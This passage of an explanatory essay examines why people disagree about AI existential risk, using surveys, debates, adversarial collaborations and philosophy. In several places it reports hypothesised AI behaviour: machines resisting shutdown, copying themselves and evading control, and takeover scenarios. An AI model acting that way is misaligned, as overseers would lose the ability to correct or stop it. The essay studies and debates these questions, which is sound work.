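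ControlAI later reported briefing over 200 parliamentarians and building a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. By contrast, the economist Noah Smith told Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, that Shapira and Yudkowsky had a record of "nil" in getting safety policy adopted, because they talk to Washington as though it were LessWrong. Smith and ControlAI could both be right, since ControlAI was counting supporters in Britain rather than policies adopted in the United States.

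In *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, Mikhail Samin (2025) recommends using the listener's questions to find out what they are missing, then supplying only that. Samin reports doing this with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and has helped build a chatbot that does it automatically. The advice is sensible because it lets the speaker measure the distance instead of guessing it. The evidence for the chatbot is thin. It has 24 ratings with a median of 5, and one of the zeros came from someone who was already convinced.

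Another approach is to choose a conclusion that needs fewer steps. In 2025 a writer on LessWrong proposed a "Mom Test" for extinction scenarios, which a story passes if an ordinary person finds it plausible without a long explanation. The test favours conventional methods and rules out bioweapons and boiling oceans. The writer reasoned that a listener who has to accept two unfamiliar dangers at once will probably accept neither.

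One reader objected that engineered diseases are a real weakness and that British civil servants had taken the threat seriously in 2023. The wider problem is that the test selects the scenarios that are easiest to believe, which may not be the most likely ones. A listener who accepts a simplified story may still not have learned why the speaker is worried.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

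Vael Gates and Collin Burns compared explanations more systematically in a 2022 pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They recruited about 28 researchers from a random selection of authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. Each researcher read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety, in a recommended order, and rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

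The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt that compares ways of thinking about future AI systems. They put a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith last, although it gave one of the fuller arguments that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In comments, they often objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that Carlsmith's talk was popular among people already committed to working on AI risk. As the curse of knowledge predicts, those people would have been poor judges of what would appeal to newcomers.

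Readers who discussed *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on LessWrong offered another interpretation, that the researchers may have liked Steinhardt's introduction because it required them to believe less. The introductions differed in their claims as well as their style, and Steinhardt's barely mentions existential risk. The researchers could also see who had written each piece, so reputation may have affected the scores. Gates and Burns asked how much people agreed with a piece, but not whether it had changed their minds. Steinhardt's introduction ranked first with an average score of 5.7 for being liked, against 5.4 for Gates's own talk in second place, a difference that could easily be chance.

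Machine-learning researchers liked Carlsmith's argument least, and a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain this, because they already know how AI systems work. Some may have had no reason to trust philosophical reasoning about machines that do not exist yet, much as Yudkowsky's non-physicists had no reason to care about simplicity. Others may have understood the reasoning and found it weak. These two groups need different replies, but we cannot tell them apart from the ratings.

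One LessWrong reader suggested introducing uncontroversial ideas first and letting researchers work out the implications. This alarmed another reader, who wanted people to choose arguments for their truth rather than their persuasiveness. The first replied that the method leaves listeners free to reject the conclusion, and that sceptics would be welcome to use it too.

### "AI as normal technology"

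So far, the speakers have been people concerned about AI risk. Sceptics also face inferential distance when they explain their views, and an exchange in 2025 shows how strange a sceptical position can sound to concerned listeners.

In April 2025 a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves itself rapidly and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In its worst branch, humanity loses control. Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will transform society gradually. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as rivals.

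Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is about to stop improving. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that a long chain of causes separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society. Companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. A more capable model speeds up only part of this. Most of the benefits and dangers arrive when people put AI to use, so there are many opportunities to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems without first solving misalignment.

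This can baffle someone who expects superintelligence soon. One reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, asked "WTF is up with the AIANT people?" (AIANT is short for "AI as normal technology"), and wondered whether their minds were "profoundly bureaucratic" or whether they were arguing a side they did not believe. Another reader suggested that people who deny the risk are comforting themselves. Sceptics often explain the views of people worried about AI in the same way. The biologist and the audience in Yudkowsky's example also blame each other's behaviour on a defect.

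Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficulty comes from a clash of *worldviews*, which are bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence that support one another. A worldview can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it. For example, the *AI 2027* team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw Narayanan and Kapoor's lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. The two replied that such scenarios make sense only to someone who already thinks the distant future can be forecast that way, and that much depends on what people choose to do.

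### The reply and what it missed

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing six claims and calling their main disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough that today's limits no longer matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply mostly talked past them because it misidentified their *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their minds. Self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, who was surprised that they had said so little about it. It matters less to them because they think that better design cannot remove the main obstacles to powerful AI, which lie outside the machine. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

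Narayanan and Kapoor's best example concerns forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander's side replied that humans evolved on the savannah, so there is no reason to expect them to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was irrelevant, because their original essay had rejected the idea that biology limits human ability. They meant people equipped with data, training and computers, and thought such teams already forecast these events nearly as well as possible.

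The complaint is only partly fair, because the reply also discussed tools and teams. It argued that forecasters have kept finding better methods since the 1980s, so anyone who declared a ceiling earlier would have been wrong. It conceded in a footnote that the ceiling might be exactly where human performance is now.

The two sides even disagree about the present. Alexander's group took a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as a sign that AI spreads quickly without waiting for institutions to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. They argue that giving people access to a tool is different from changing how they work. They also complain that each side grows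 more certain as evidence comes in.

On other points, the reply clarified the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project answered that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also compared AI safety to defending against fraudulent emails, which relies mostly on filters and monitoring. The project accepted this comparison for weaker systems, but thought a superintelligence would be more like a hostile national spy agency, against which ordinary precautions fail. Both sides therefore accept monitoring but disagree about how capable an AI it will have to contain.

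### A statement of common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have also had eight to ten moderated conversations with people of other views in about a year, and that these work better than exchanging essays. Each side can correct a misunderstanding immediately, and editing the conversation before publication makes it easier to ask stupid questions. García Martínez's parliamentarians were grateful for the chance to ask such questions too.

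In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at a Washington research centre. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

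The statement's most useful step was to define "strong AGI", because people use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) in many ways. The signatories took strong AGI to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. Using this definition, the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and would mean that their view had failed. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon, and much less about how it would affect the world.

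The statement also corrected some impressions that the two titles had left. The *AI 2027* team considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible but earlier than they expected. The median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. Both sides consider misalignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical decisions. They also want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that watch for secret, rapid AI progress.

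The two sides still disagree greatly about how strong AGI could come about. The *AI 2027* team expects AI companies to automate their own research and then advance very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two sides also disagree about whether outside controls would still work on a superhuman system. When a reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, the signatories had no agreed list, though they were working on measures that would tell their two predicted futures apart.

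Breakthroughs in AI may not settle the dispute by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI to affect society gradually even if its abilities keep improving fast. It is easier to test their view by watching how quickly organisations change the way they work.

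## What discussion has done to opinions about AI risk

If inferential distance is the main reason people dismiss claims about AI risk, people who know the arguments should dismiss the claims less often. Explanations should also change people's minds, especially if the subject is new to them. And if concerned people and sceptics spend long enough explaining their views to each other, those views should move closer together.

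Researchers have gathered some evidence on each of these predictions, mostly from small studies. Newcomers often change their minds, but when well-informed people from both sides spent eight weeks arguing, they ended almost as far apart as they began.

### Do sceptics know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) The experts rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

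Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Squaring it shows that only about 5% of the variation in one answer goes along with variation in the other, so an expert's familiarity with the concept would tell you very little about how worried they are.

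Some of Field's other comparisons look more striking. One of the four ideas was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Many experts did not know the safety literature, though the survey's best-known figure exaggerates this. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it.

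Knowing the term is also an imperfect sign of knowing the idea. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have accepted much of the idea without recognising the term. Others may know the term but not several steps of the argument.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. People who find the topic silly will probably read less about it than people who find it alarming, and stop before they learn the vocabulary.

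A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with safety concepts and their opinion of the risks. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruits from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average rating for the statement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety concepts far better than anyone else. In a sample this small, ten or so such people could account for much of the correlation of −0.23, whatever first made them worried.

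The experts who doubt the risk know slightly less about the arguments, as inferential distance predicts. But the link is weak, and it would probably exist even if explanations never changed anyone's mind. A better test is to explain the arguments to people and see whether their opinions change.

### Five minutes of reading and an hour of conversation

Field tried this too. Each expert rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages that the survey software assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

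Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no significant effect, and the warnings raised it about as little as the WIRED article did. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a fairly large effect.

The readings also took less than five minutes, which is unlikely to be enough for an argument with many unfamiliar steps. This result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea of inferential distance, but it is stronger evidence against the view that experts would agree after seeing the argument once.

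Some of the readers had evidently followed their passage and rejected a step in it. One objected to projecting AI trends forward, pointing out that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. More explanation might have helped if the passage had left out a good reason to expect the trend to continue, but not if the reader already knew the reason and thought it was bad.

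In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. In the interviews, Gates presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems would be dangerous. The first was that they will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited.

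The researchers disagreed about both arguments. Some thought that nobody would give a machine an objective that caused these problems, or that testing and human oversight would catch them in time. Others pointed out that humans are also misaligned with each other, and society still functions. LeCun and Zador had made similar objections in 2019, after years in the field, so raising such an objection doesn't show that someone has failed to understand the arguments.

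In the later interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. This figure is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would be about 25%.

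Gates wrote to the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 contacted replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. Those who had reported changing their minds during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect, which suggests that they had not reported the change just to be polite.

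It is less clear what they now believed, because a "lasting effect" could mean more worry, less worry or just more interest in the subject. Of 30 people who said at some point that human-level AI would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, which is a real change of view but does not amount to alarm. An hour of friendly conversation about almost any subject might also leave an impression, and Gates had no comparison group to test for this.

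The two studies suggest that an hour of conversation changes opinions more than five minutes of reading does. That fits the idea of inferential distance well, because a conversation leaves time for more steps of the argument and lets the listener ask about missing ones. But Field compared people's ratings before and after, while Gates asked people whether they felt their opinions had changed, and people may report a change that would barely show up in their ratings.

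### A book talk at Harvard

The clearest evidence that explanation changes newcomers' opinions comes from a public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out the argument and raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

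The main question was how likely future AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people moved depended strongly on how much they already knew:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
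|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.)

As inferential distance predicts, people who lacked most of the steps changed their opinions most, while people who already had them mostly kept theirs. The fall among the experts means little because it comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of Kestin's objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values.

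However, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers who were asked a similar question about the probability of catastrophe in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median answer of 5%. So the event is much better evidence of how an hour of explanation affects newcomers who are already worried than of how it would affect people who think the idea is ridiculous.

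The speaker and the interviewer also wrote the study. The answers were anonymous, but people who have just heard a speaker argue for a conclusion may still feel some pressure to agree with it. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known only "a little" before. That would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

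The Harvard results also count against the idea that sceptics simply know less. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates no higher than people who had heard little. Afterwards, those with less exposure tended to give the higher estimates. If they had only been missing some steps in the argument, one would expect the two groups to end up with similar estimates.

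There are several possible reasons for this. The newcomers had heard the case for worry from its co-author, and may not yet have known the best replies. The experts may have heard the case so often that they had stopped giving it enough weight. Or the newcomers may have had weaker opinions that any good speaker could have changed. It would be useful to repeat the evening with a sceptic on stage. If newcomers then became less worried as readily as these became more worried, the change would be better evidence of how easily newcomers are persuaded than of how risky AI is.

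### A debate with both sides on stage

The closest thing to such a comparison is a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and reasoning. The audience voted before and after the debate.

At the start of the Munk debate on AI, 67% of the audience thought that AI poses an existential threat. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions by the end. The blog Global Nerdy puts the sceptical side's gain at 4%. The sceptics won on either figure, because the side that gains votes wins a Munk debate, but a clear majority still believed in the threat.

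A yes-or-no vote doesn't register a change from 90% sure to 60% sure, and people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals. The debaters also had to share the time and answer each other, so neither side could make a long argument without interruption.

Still, an audience that heard both cases from leading scientists hardly changed its views, while the less informed part of the Harvard audience heard mainly one case and changed its views a lot. Explanation does change newcomers' minds, and more so when it lasts an hour than when it lasts five minutes. Nobody has shown that the steps of the argument cause the change, rather than the speaker or the absence of an opponent.

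### A tournament and its critics

Longer exchanges should be better at separating these possibilities, because both sides can explain their views fully and answer every objection. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists in various dangers to humanity worked alongside superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. All participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

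By the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write the reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, thought the tournament had been a poor test. He wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb them.

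The concerned side may not have explained itself well, either. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted spending so much time on LessWrong that it had become easy to mostly forget that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype. McCluskey had come unprepared to argue otherwise, an example of the curse of knowledge.

### Eight weeks of explanation

The institute then organised a second project to address these objections. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

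Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them as people who could explain their views clearly.

This was an *adversarial collaboration*, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for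 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The forecasts concerned an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined more narrowly than usual. They counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines would not count.

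The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change that very weak evidence would justify: a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. To reach the 25% at which the concerned group started, the median sceptic would have needed a ratio of about 333. The sceptics' average forecast fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error at the start.

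Six of the 11 people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and nobody in the group raised theirs. But the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main cause. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said this public and political response had made them more hopeful. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. The fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which is also a bad outcome, and the sixth gave no reason.

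### Did they understand each other?

Inferential distance could still explain the result if the two sides had failed to understand each other's arguments over the eight weeks. To check, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides, then compared each group's arguments for its own view with the other group's version of them.

Each group summarised the other's arguments well. The sceptics' main points were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people will probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants listed nearly the same points when they summarised the sceptics. The sceptics could explain the concerned participants' arguments that aligning AI is technically difficult, that AI had advanced faster than people expected, that instrumental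 convergence may be likely, and that competition may make developers careless.

One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission could matter because the sceptics' own leading argument has the same form, that many things would have to happen for there to be a catastrophe. Whether a long list of conditions makes catastrophe or survival unlikely depends on which outcome one expects by default. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the omitted point, so it may not have come up often.

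Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks. A person can learn to repeat an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. Even so, if the test is explaining an argument back to the people who hold it, most participants had crossed the inferential distance, and doing so changed their opinions very little.

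The study's organisers chose the sceptics partly because their estimates were below 1% after months of argument in the tournament, and the concerned participants because they were committed enough to represent their side. Both groups were therefore unusually unlikely to change their minds. The result is strong evidence that informed people can go on disagreeing, but we can't infer from it how a typical outsider would respond to 80 hours of explanation.

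The pattern is similar outside AI risk. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes what scholars said after taking part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often gained a more nuanced view of the problem.

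### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes and came up with about 250 ideas, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, people estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

A good crux is hard to find when one side's probability is very low. A consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

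METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance. Of all the questions considered, the answer to this one was expected to bring the two sides closest together.

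The forecasts of two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, show how much the answer would help:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At present | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If testers did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. They expect to end up closer only because both think testers probably won't find them, in which case Yael would worry less. When the two outcomes are weighted by their chances, the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of its size. Blake is less movable than most of the sceptics here. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise.

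Several popular topics turned out to be nearly useless as cruxes. Neither side would learn much from faster economic growth in the 2020s, or from AI that writes academic articles and popular apps. People also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely. Some would take such growth as evidence that people can control very powerful AI, and others would take it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

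Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it trusts would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics cared more about superforecasters, and their median estimate would rise to 1% if the superforecasters changed their minds.

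Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because, if well-informed people changed their minds, that would be a sign of surprising new evidence. But it also means that each side relies on different people to interpret the evidence, so more explanation from people a side doesn't rely on may not help.

### Agreement about the long run

The two groups agreed about more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by then AI will outperform humans in over 95% of the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters such as the death of half of humanity or a collapse in well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

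The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful AI widely.

Many of the sceptics also did not find their own numbers reassuring. One said a 1% risk is a high risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. An outsider who hears only that these people are sceptics could easily misunderstand what they believe.

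### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that go well beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Karger, the sceptics also see the world as more resilient, and the groups differ over how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

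The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps of logic, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting. That is why the METR question matters to many sceptics, who did not find theoretical arguments about machines resisting shutdown very persuasive but would pay attention to a demonstration.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One asked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on every subject or only on AI risk, which would look like special pleading. Another thought they had no choice but to rely on long arguments, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come, which takes several steps. A third replied that this might excuse the concerned side but did not make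 its forecasts more accurate, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong.

The institute has not yet tested whether the two groups would differ in the same way on other subjects. If they did, the dispute would be partly about method, and explaining how AI works would not be enough to settle it.

Inferential distance could still explain the disagreement if the step the sceptics are missing is a reason to trust arguments of this kind. But if every lasting disagreement counts as a missing step, no result could count against the hypothesis. The sceptics also had a reason for their distrust, and the concerned participants understood it well enough to write it down.

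Inferential distance explains the opinions of newcomers well, since these often change within an hour, but it is a poor explanation for people who have heard the arguments and can repeat them. If they still think the risk is tiny, they probably disagree with a step in the argument.

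## How much the feeling of absurdity proves

Few people spend 80 hours on the arguments about AI risk, as the sceptics in the eight-week project did. Most hear the conclusion, find it absurd and go no further. Whether this is sensible or leads them to reject a true claim depends on what kind of absurdity they have noticed and how well they know the subject.

### Four things people mean by "absurd"

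Nobody needs evidence to reject a claim that contradicts itself, such as a report of a married bachelor. Spelling out the contradiction is still worthwhile, because unfamiliar ideas can look contradictory when they are not. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, which sounds impossible because the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. But you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on forever, and every number gets a partner.

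Other claims conflict with well-tested knowledge. An engine that runs forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested since the nineteenth century. An inventor selling one is far more likely to be mistaken or dishonest than right.

People also call a claim absurd when it describes something unlike anything they have experienced, such as a superintelligence. This is a much weaker objection, because many inventions were once just as unfamiliar.

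Finally, a claim may be embarrassing to believe. Someone who brings up human extinction at dinner may worry about sounding like a crank, but that embarrassment depends mostly on what the other guests think. When the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the subject became easier to raise, though their signatures didn't change how dangerous AI was.

The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not contradict itself, and no known law of nature rules it out. People who call it absurd usually mean that it is strange or embarrassing. LeCun and other informed sceptics have better objections, about what engineers will do and how quickly AI will improve. A detailed story about how AI might kill everyone could still break a law of physics, which would be a strong objection to that story.

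### Moore's reply

The best defence of trusting the feeling of absurdity comes from an old dispute about whether people know anything. A philosophical sceptic points out that a brain in a vat, fed the right signals, would have exactly the experiences you are having now. You therefore cannot tell from your senses whether you are such a brain, so the sceptic concludes that you do not know you have hands.

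The philosopher G. E. Moore replied that he was more certain that he had hands than he was of the sceptic's premises. He concluded that at least one premise must be false, even if he could not say which.

It is legitimate to doubt an argument's premises because its conclusion seems absurd. A valid argument shows only that you cannot accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. The probability that all the premises are true therefore cannot be higher than the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance must give the premises at most a 1% chance of all being true, while someone who is confident that they are all true must be at least as confident of the conclusion. Logic does not settle which of these two people should change their mind.

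Thomas Kelly defended a version of Moore's reply in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005). Kelly accepts that a belief's initial plausibility is not enough to protect it, as the philosopher Susanna Rinard explains in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. His argument starts from how philosophers treat counterexamples. Many once defined knowledge as a true belief held for good reasons. But suppose you read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say you knew the time. One or two such cases were enough to make most philosophers give up the definition.

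Kelly reasons that if a single case can defeat a general principle, the sceptic's argument is vulnerable. It needs a general principle about knowledge or evidence, and that principle conflicts with a huge number of cases in which people plainly know things.

Moore's reply is much weaker against claims about AI, because you have seen and used your hands all your life, while nobody has seen the year 2100. The closest equivalent to Kelly's many cases is the long record of years in which humanity survived and predictions of doom failed. That record is evidence, but humanity survived all those years without a superintelligence, so how much it counts depends on how closely a superintelligence would resemble earlier inventions. This resemblance is one of the main things the concerned and the sceptics disagree about.

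### The incredulous stare

David Lewis, one of the most influential philosophers of the late twentieth century, faced this reaction for much of his career. He held that every way the world could have been is a world as real as ours but completely cut off from it. Some of these worlds contain talking donkeys. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, recounts that this view, called *modal realism*, met with "incredulous stares" even from philosophers who used possible worlds in their own work.

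Healy's *David Lewis* (2002) describes the incredulous stare as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps with some ridicule, that comes without any counterargument. Lewis admitted that he did not know how to refute one.

According to Bricker, Lewis agreed that his theory, modal realism, clashed severely with common sense and that this counted seriously against it. He never thought his case was decisive, but he believed the theory's benefits could outweigh this problem. It gave him a simple account of what "possible" and "necessary" mean, and he argued that less startling theories either could not provide one or had serious problems of their own.

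Lewis was otherwise a defender of common sense. In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), he begins with ordinary things he knows, such as what penguins eat, and says that serious and lasting doubt about such knowledge would be absurd. A reader of Leiter Reports' *David Lewis on his approach to philosophy* (2024), which discusses a lecture where Lewis took a similar line, asked whether this was the same guy who had defended modal realism. The two positions are compatible if a clash with common sense counts against a theory but can be outweighed by the theory's benefits. For Lewis, modal realism had large benefits, while doubting ordinary knowledge had very few.

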